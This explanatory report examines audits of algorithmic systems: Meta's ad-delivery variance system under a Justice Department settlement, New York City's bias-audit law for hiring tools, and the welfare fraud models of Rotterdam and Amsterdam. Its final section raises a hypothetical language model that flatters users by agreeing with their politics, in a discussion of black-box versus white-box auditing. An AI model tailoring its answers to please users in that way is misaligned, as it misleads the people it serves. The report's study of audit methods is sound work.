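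The model receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, but not anyone's race or sex. To calculate those figures, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. It then adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. Advertisers do not learn how the system changed their bids or what the changes cost them.

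### Targets and the paid reviewer

Meta did not have to keep every ad below a given variance. In January 2023 it agreed with the Justice Department on the percentage of housing ads that had to stay within 10% and within 5%, with targets that rose in three steps during the year. The final ones then applied until the settlement ended. These are the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views, next to the results that Guidehouse verified for May to August 2024:

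| Ads that must stay within the limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of slightly lower targets covered all housing ads with at least 300 views, and Meta met those too.

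Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was a second-party auditor. Meta proposed and paid it, which raises the usual doubts about its independence, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row per ad, giving the views by group and Meta's own variance figure. Guidehouse recalculated the variances, and its results matched Meta's to the decimal point on all eight targets, which is unsurprising because both firms applied the same formula to the same counts.

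Guidehouse, the reviewer, tested Meta's methods and checked its data for faults, so Imana and colleagues are a little unfair when they write that it "simply computes" the figures from Meta's data. It created 10 million fictional users and 10,000 fictional ads, had Meta run them through its sampling and race estimation, and compared the output with its own. It also examined possible faults in the real data. When it assumed that every ad with a suspect sample or inconsistent counts had failed, the share of ads within the 10% limit for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1% for ads with at least 300 views.

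The main criticism still holds, though, because Guidehouse could not independently confirm that Meta's counts were right. It saw no records of individual users and ran no ads of its own. The settlement entitled Guidehouse to any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court would settle disputes. This was a stronger right than the academics had, since the settlement gave them no access comparable to what EU rules give researchers. But compliance meant meeting the agreed targets, none of which concerned how many people an ad reached or what it cost.

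### The 2025 evaluation

Imana and colleagues studied reach and cost. One of the four, Aleksandra Korolova, had worked on the 2019 delivery study, and they adapted its method of paired ads. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switched on the Variance Reduction System, and once without the label. Running a real housing ad without the label breaks Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services instead.

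The ads targeted North Carolina voters, in lists of 30,000 with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. Six ads, three lists, and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs.

Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads without the system.

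These figures somewhat overstate how well the system worked. Only Meta knows the make-up of the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. They measured how far those same ads differed from that average. If the system had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix, the test would have missed it. The results do show that ads with very different content reached much more similar audiences when the system was on, which is most of what it was meant to achieve.

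With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the price of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both of the groups being compared saw the ad less than before. Where the gap narrowed in those four tests, it was because the group that had been ahead lost more viewers than the other group.

The exact percentages may not apply to real housing ads, because the researchers didn't test any. They also showed the two ads in each pair to different lists of voters, to stop the ads from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could have differed. And if Meta treats ads labelled as housing differently in some other way, the researchers would have mistaken that for an effect of the system. Still, reach fell in most of the pairs, and readers could not have learned this from Guidehouse's reports.

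The researchers also tried splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person, than the Variance Reduction System did. Advertisers would rarely know enough about their audiences to do this themselves, so Meta would have to do it for them. That could be legally awkward, because the Justice Department had accused Meta of sorting users by protected traits. Meta's system withholds race and sex from the model that changes the bids, which may be partly why it is less efficient.

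### Gaps in the targets

Imana and colleagues found two further problems in the settlement's wording. One is that the targets count views, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly balanced if the eligible audience were half men and half women. They recommend counting people instead.

The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many people see it, so Meta could meet them with small ads and leave the largest ones uncorrected. The settlement allowed 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit for race. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads on Meta's services, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views.

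Nobody has shown that Meta did this. In Guidehouse's figures, ads with more than 1,000 views met the limits slightly more often than the wider group that included ads with fewer views, which is mildly reassuring. But 1,000 views is a low threshold, and a few very large campaigns could be far over the limit without affecting the percentages. Guidehouse had view counts for each ad, so it could have checked for such campaigns if that had been part of its task.

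### After June 2026

Meta's duty to meet the targets ended with the settlement on 27 June 2026. Neither the department nor Meta seems to have announced an extension or said whether the system is still running. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but it sets no limit on variance and requires no reviewer.

Public reporting appears to have stopped much earlier. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. The department has not updated the page since January 2025. Five more four-month periods remained before the settlement ended. Guidehouse may have kept checking Meta's compliance, and Meta may have kept passing, but the public record does not show it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) calls 2025 a year of "institutional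 adoption and deregulation" for AI in housing. That would fit a loss of interest at the department, though an outdated web page is weak evidence of one.

Some of the earlier restrictions have outlasted the settlement. In January 2025, Meta extended its audience restrictions for housing and job ads to financial products. A Meta help page archived by ConductAtlas (2026) still listed housing as a special ad category in early September 2026. These sources don't show whether Meta still corrects ad delivery.

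Meta had voluntarily extended the Variance Reduction System to job and credit ads, which offer the best clue to what it does without a binding target. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad with a housing label, its audience was 43–44% Black. With a job or credit label, the audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the 60–65% the ad reached with no label. The evidence is limited to one ad tested on three lists of voters, but it suggests that the system did much less where no court required results.

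Anyone could repeat the experiment to check whether the system still works on housing ads. The 36 pairs had a combined budget of $1,440, and the researchers used only tools that Meta offers to every advertiser.

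## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to every employer in the city that uses certain hiring software. Unlike Meta's court-supervised settlement, it sets no numerical targets. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed the law in 2021 and it took effect in January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it only on 5 July 2023.

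### Which tools count, and who decides

The law covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. A tool that only screens CVs before interviews can count. However, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a manager's opinion.

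Two employers can use the same scoring software and have different obligations under the law. It applies to an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not to one that gives the score 40% and an interview 60%. A candidate would get the same score from both and could not tell which employer needed an audit.

Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and candidates have no formal way to challenge that decision. The companies that make the software have no duties under the law, largely because most are outside the city's jurisdiction. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reviews the public comments on the draft rule and finds that campaign groups had warned that employers could declare themselves exempt by using the condition about how much a tool contributes to a decision. These groups asked the city to remove the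 condition, but the city kept it, as industry groups wanted.

### The audit, the summary and the notice

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. Employers may still choose and pay their auditors, so these are second-party audits. The audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so they would not detect bias against disabled or older applicants.

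An employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants in each group, the results, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. It does not have to send anything to the city, which keeps no central collection of audits.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, and can do so on their website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but under the rule employers need not provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

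Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so a year-long breach could cost about half a million dollars or many times that. Candidates cannot sue under the law.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 192 of 800 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. Auditors calculate it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

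US regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule" as a rule of thumb in employment cases. Under it, an impact ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of discrimination that the employer may have to justify. With one fewer woman, the tool in the example would fall below 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the sample audits in the city's rule, a tool that scores "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, though it might break federal law.

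For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss bias in the employer's actual decisions. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, which the audit would not show.

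### How pooled data can hide bias

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Under the city's rule, an employer may rely on such an audit if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. An employer with enough data for a sound audit of its own may still rely on a pooled one if it contributes data, and the rule sets no minimum for its share of the pool.

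The danger is that opposite biases can cancel out:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 (women) |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 (men) |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish the perfect score in the last row. Real biases will rarely cancel out completely, but a moderate bias at one employer can easily go undetected when its data is pooled with data from twenty others.

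Pooling can also show a disparity that doesn't exist at any individual employer. Suppose employer A has 100 male and 20 female applicants and selects half of each group, while employer B has 20 male and 100 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate, but the pooled impact ratio for women is 0.38 because most women applied to the employer with the lower selection rate.

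Allowing pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful result. The rule could have addressed the drawback of pooling by requiring each employer to publish its own figures next to the pooled ones.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, and only 11 employers had posted both. The researchers drew most of the sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

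The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use hiring software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool isn't covered. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had an audit and kept it private. It may also have posted the report where the students did not look. The students could have missed notices too, because employers can send them by email and the students did not apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a breach from an exemption.

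The researchers emailed the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the students had missed, which suggests that ordinary applicants would also struggle to find them. Another employer said it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere, so the law may have had some effect that cannot be seen by counting reports.

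Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the study began, though nobody outside the company knows why.

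### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched for longer and found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. The earlier study found nine low ratios in 386, a much smaller share, partly because it counted ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. If low ratios occurred at random at the earlier study's rate, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one. Many of the groups are also small enough for a low ratio to arise by chance. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

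Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either all or none of them. Suppose the tool in the earlier example had also assessed 200 people whose sex was unknown. If all 200 were women and the tool selected none of them, the women's selection rate would be 192 in 1,000, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.64. If it selected all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.31.

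Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80, compared with 28% if the missing people resemble the known applicants in race and sex. These percentages show that some of the published ratios can establish little, but they are not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

When audits pooled data from several employers, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools with results that probably came from the same calculations. This may have been legal, but a JetBlue applicant would learn little from the audit about JetBlue's own hiring.

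The rule allows auditors to use invented "test data" when there is too little data on real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the result could not show anything about the tool. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Such an announcement is close to audit washing, even if the vendor did not intend it that way.

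### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the aim of the law but thought it worked badly. The sample was small, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rule on behalf of campaign groups. But many interviewees sold audits or related services, so they had little commercial reason to criticize the law.

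The auditors' main practical problem was getting access to data. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty to hand it over. One auditor called vendors the "only adversarial" party in the process and described having to press them for data. Others said that non-disclosure agreements were an obstacle. A mandated audit should make access easier than an uninvited one does, but the law gave auditors no right to the evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also notes that the rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

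Auditors also had wide freedom to choose the data. One said that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". That auditor denied doing this, and the study did not show that anyone had. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city does not allow. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women.

The interviewees disagreed about what independence meant. Some combined audits with advice on fixing the tool, while others thought an auditor should never advise a client. The researchers also heard that some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. That looks like a clear breach, since the rule bars anyone employed by the company that uses the tool from acting as its auditor.

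Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. These auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.80. If they are right, the mostly favourable ratios in the Cornell study reflect what employers chose to publish more than how the tools perform.

### The Comptroller's review

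In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, examined procedures, made test complaints and repeated some of the enforcing agency's checks. Timko and Schmidt summarize the method and the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

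The agency mostly waited for complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The staff then re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the agency had already reviewed. The agency had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, including some with the auditors' independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so its finding of only one problem deserves little confidence.

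All 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so uninvited researchers had done some of the regulator's work. The check therefore covered only companies that had published something, and left out employers that had wrongly declared themselves exempt or had hidden their audits.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and get more help from the technology office. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

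That refusal undermines the agency's claim about violations. Candidates may not know that software scored them, and they almost never know how much weight the employer gave the score. Employers are supposed to notify candidates about the tool, but an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to do so. Complaints would therefore probably be few whether violations were rare or common.

Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the agency investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. The agency's reply supports the Comptroller, since it blamed a lack of resources, not a lack of power. The agency did lack resources. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

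### A better-funded agency in 2026

Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws.

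This makes enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but the agency also has to pursue personalized pricing, subscriptions and hidden fees. In August 2026, a Washington Legal Foundation (2026) briefing for employers still cited the enforcement gaps that the Comptroller had found. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves the audit requirements for employers unchanged.

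### Was the law worth having?

One auditor defended the law as a "first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that makes later ones better. This defense has some merit, because hiring audit results were mostly private before 2023 and anyone can now read over a hundred of them. More than half contain at least one ratio that could embarrass the employer. Researchers needed these documents to show how pooling and missing data distort the figures.

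The law also helped create a market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms that carried out the published audits. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to start documenting their systems and thinking about wider risks. This is a benefit, although the evidence for it comes from people who sell audits, and a market for audits does not by itself protect applicants.

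The defence is weaker on enforcement. Campaign groups had told the city that employers would use a generous exemption, so it did not need experience to foresee this. The city could have required every employer with a scoring tool to register it, including those that claimed an exemption, which would have given the agency a list to check.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting summaries from websites, but had no right to the data behind them. Researcher access would have let them use each employer's selection rates to check whether pooling employers' data had hidden a bias. With anonymised records, they could also have tested the cutoffs employers actually used, or looked for bias by age or disability. They would still have needed something like a register to know which employers to ask.

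We cannot tell from the existing record whether hiring has become fairer. Of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to reuse the previous year's data, while others covered a new period, so a change in the ratio could come from the data as easily as from the tool.

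## Welfare fraud scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Journalists in the Netherlands got far more data from two city governments than researchers could get from New York's employers, because public bodies must answer freedom-of-information requests. Rotterdam gave them the model it used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations, and accidentally included the data behind it. Amsterdam was trying to build a fairer model and let the same newsroom check whether it had succeeded.

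### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to estimate how likely each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients was to be breaking the rules. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the version that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021.

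The model used 315 variables about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood and knowledge of Dutch. Of these, 54 recorded caseworkers' opinions, for example of someone's appearance, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center. A caseworker's general comments became a 1 if there were any and a 0 if there were none, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

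This information went through 500 decision trees. In each tree, up to nine yes-or-no questions led to a number, and each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors. The model combined the numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. Rotterdam then ranked all recipients by score and referred people in the top 10% for investigation, an average of about 1,000 a year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. The city cut or ended some people's benefits because of small errors.

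The model was trained on data about 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city checked at random. The training data did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form.

### The city's audit office

The Rekenkamer Rotterdam is a public audit office that examines the city government. It has a legal right to the city's cooperation and to any documents it considers necessary, according to its research handbook, the *Onderzoekshandboek*. It does not depend on fees from the department it examines.

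In April 2021 Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie*, a critical report on the city's algorithms. It found that nobody could trace how the developers of the welfare model had settled ethical questions, and that recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their selection. The office also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy (a variable that stands in for another) and so produce biased results. It described this as a risk, not a measured effect.

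The city's internal auditors had been more reassuring. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the Dutch lower house, the government reported that the auditors thought the developers had considered carefully how to prevent bias. It added that the inputs contained no protected characteristics "such as nationality". But in the same answer it gave age as an example of a protected characteristic, and age was the most influential variable in the model that the reporters later obtained. The auditors may have examined an earlier version, but anyone with a list of the variables could have questioned the assurance about protected characteristics.

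The Rekenkamer's report led members of parliament to question the government the next day. Three days later, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop the profiling until its legality was clear. The city accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations and suspended the model later in 2021. The WIRED article links the suspension to the outside review, while Rotterdam told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had found bias it could not remove. The review and the tests probably both contributed. The reporters' investigation cannot have contributed, because it appeared in March 2023, although the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits it with forcing the suspension.

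Audit offices can also return to a subject and cover many systems at once. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* reports that when the Rekenkamer looked again, it found over 60 possibly risky algorithms, while the city's public register listed only 20. At national level, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) applied the same set of tests to both simple and complex systems.

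### A year of negotiation for one file

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than a hundred public records requests in eight European countries. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) describes how the reporters got the Rotterdam model. The city first released the model's source code, a list of variables, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the broadcaster VPRO, had used similar code and documents. It found that the city had investigated thousands of high-scoring recipients since 2018 and ended the benefits of hundreds. But without the trained model, the reporters could not work out how it scored different groups.

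Rotterdam refused to release the model file because fraudsters might use it to game the system. The reporters answered that people can hardly change their age or most of the other traits that affected their scores. In informal talks, the city agreed to create artificial data for training a similar model and, at another point, to let the reporters run tests on the real data on a computer with no outside connection, but it backed out both times. In September 2022 an appeal committee heard the case, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the file.

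The reporters got the training data by luck. Rotterdam had refused to release it on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. But the web page with the charts also contained the individual records, without names or postcodes. The reporters stored the records securely, used them for their tests and planned to delete them after publication. Rotterdam reported the leak to its privacy officer and asked for the data to be deleted.

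Freedom-of-information law can provide deep access, but slowly. The reporters approached dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam supplied its model. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that a full public account came six years after the model was deployed. The reporters doubt that they would have succeeded without the informal talks. A company that sells hiring software would not have had to answer a freedom-of-information request.

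### What the tests found

The main test changed one attribute at a time. To test gender, for example, the reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Everything else about each person stayed the same, so any difference in the scores had to come from gender. They repeated this for all 315 variables and also compared the actual groups in the unaltered data.

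Comparing people's actual scores gave different results from changing one trait at a time. Women's actual scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone produced a gap of almost 0.02, because other traits had partly offset the effect of gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. Parents were heavily overrepresented among high scorers, but having a child had little effect by itself, so most of their overrepresentation came from traits that tend to accompany parenthood.

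Age had a much larger effect than gender. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch skills to poor, 2.22 times as many people crossed the high-risk threshold as when they set them to good.

WIRED showed how small effects added up by changing a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, step by step, into "Sara", an invented single mother. People ranked above 27,000 risked an investigation.

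| Change | Places moved up | New rank out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting profile | – | 16,815 |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The training data helps explain the result for age, the most influential variable in the model. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have contained about 880 of them, but the city's data contained only 52.

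The tests could not show whether the higher scores were wrong. Rotterdam did not release the results of past investigations, so the reporters could not check whether women or young people broke the rules more often. The city also knew little about this, because past investigations had targeted some groups more than others. The high-risk cut-off came from training data with unusually high scores, though other cut-offs gave similar results.

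Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection, so the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell's description of it as "essentially random guessing" seems slightly too harsh. If random checks find a broken rule in 21% of cases, the model would find one in about 32%, but about two in three of the people it selected would still have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. In 2021, when the model was still in use or had only recently been suspended, city councillor Richard Moti had said there was "no bias in both the input and output".

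### What the documents would have shown

The documents alone raised serious doubts. They showed that the city used age, gender and some 20 language variables, that age mattered most, and that the model was not very accurate. The source code contained a test for overrepresented groups. Rotterdam confirmed that it had never run this test, but said it had run similar ones.

An auditor with only these papers could not have measured how much poor Dutch language skills raised a score, or found that other traits were hiding part of the effect of gender. The auditor would also have needed data on the training sample to discover that it included too few young people. The Rekenkamer's warning was correct and probably helped to end the model's use, so an audit can lead to change without such figures. But if the city had disputed the warning, the Rekenkamer would have found it harder to respond without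 them.

### Amsterdam's fairer model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Unlike Rotterdam's model, which assessed existing recipients, it assessed new welfare applications. It used 15 variables, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

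The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, whose contract cost €35,000, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. The city responded to its criticism by using fewer variables and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

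That objection would apply even to an unbiased model, so no bias test could have resolved it. Such distrust also exists outside Amsterdam. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that even a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged without any consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city took the number of people wrongly flagged in each group as a share of everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much depends on that choice. These are its figures for the original model:

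| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both can be true because staff had judged a larger share of the non-Dutch applications to be worth investigating (about 60% compared with 47%, calculated from the table). When such rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The staff's judgements may also have been biased, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective.

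To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more weight to sound ones, and did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before, but the share of investigations that found a problem barely rose. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications, so the comparison with human performance is less certain than the figures on bias.

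In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. The Netherlands Court of Audit had warned in 2022 that withdrawing an algorithm can also carry risks.

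### Why the bias changed direction

The training data partly explains the failure. More than half of the cases in it had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many applicants. Raising the cut-off score could have fixed this, but the high share of such cases does not explain why the bias reversed.

Lighthouse Reports found no definite cause for the reversal. The correction may have fitted the earlier applicants too closely and overshot with new ones. The standard of comparison may also have changed, since staff in the first test re-examined old files, while investigators in the pilot handled live cases.

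Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (both figures are invented), a rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 women and 120 men were wrongly flagged. A model that treated both sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. If 25% of the men were wrongly flagged, the same 22% difference would arise by chance only about one time in seventy, so chance becomes a weaker explanation as the error rate rises.

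The city's tests were also too narrow, because it corrected only for nationality and did not check whether applicants had children. Lighthouse found that full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction increased their disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women. The results of a bias test therefore hold only for the groups, the measure and the applicants it used, and a city has to repeat the test once the model is in use.

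### How deep an audit has to go

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, because queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. For example, a language model might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only test for this by trying many conversations, while a white-box auditor can also check whether the model's internals contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence that the model will not adapt its answers to them. They also fear that limited access will become the norm, since outside audits of leading models had, as far as the public knew, been black-box up to 2024.

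The reply is that simple access has repeatedly been enough to expose harm, as it was with facial analysis and Facebook's ad delivery. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests are cheaper and that an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer retrains the model. It accepts that such tests are not enough in every context, and recommends stating the hypothesis before working out what access is needed to test it.

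That advice fits the Dutch cases well. To learn whether gender changed a score, the Rotterdam reporters needed realistic records and a way to run them through the model. They had the whole model file, but this test treated it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. To explain the results for young people, they needed the training data. To learn whether the model wrongly flagged women more often, they would have needed the outcomes of investigations, which access to the model could not provide. Amsterdam provided figures on those outcomes, which showed the reversed bias.

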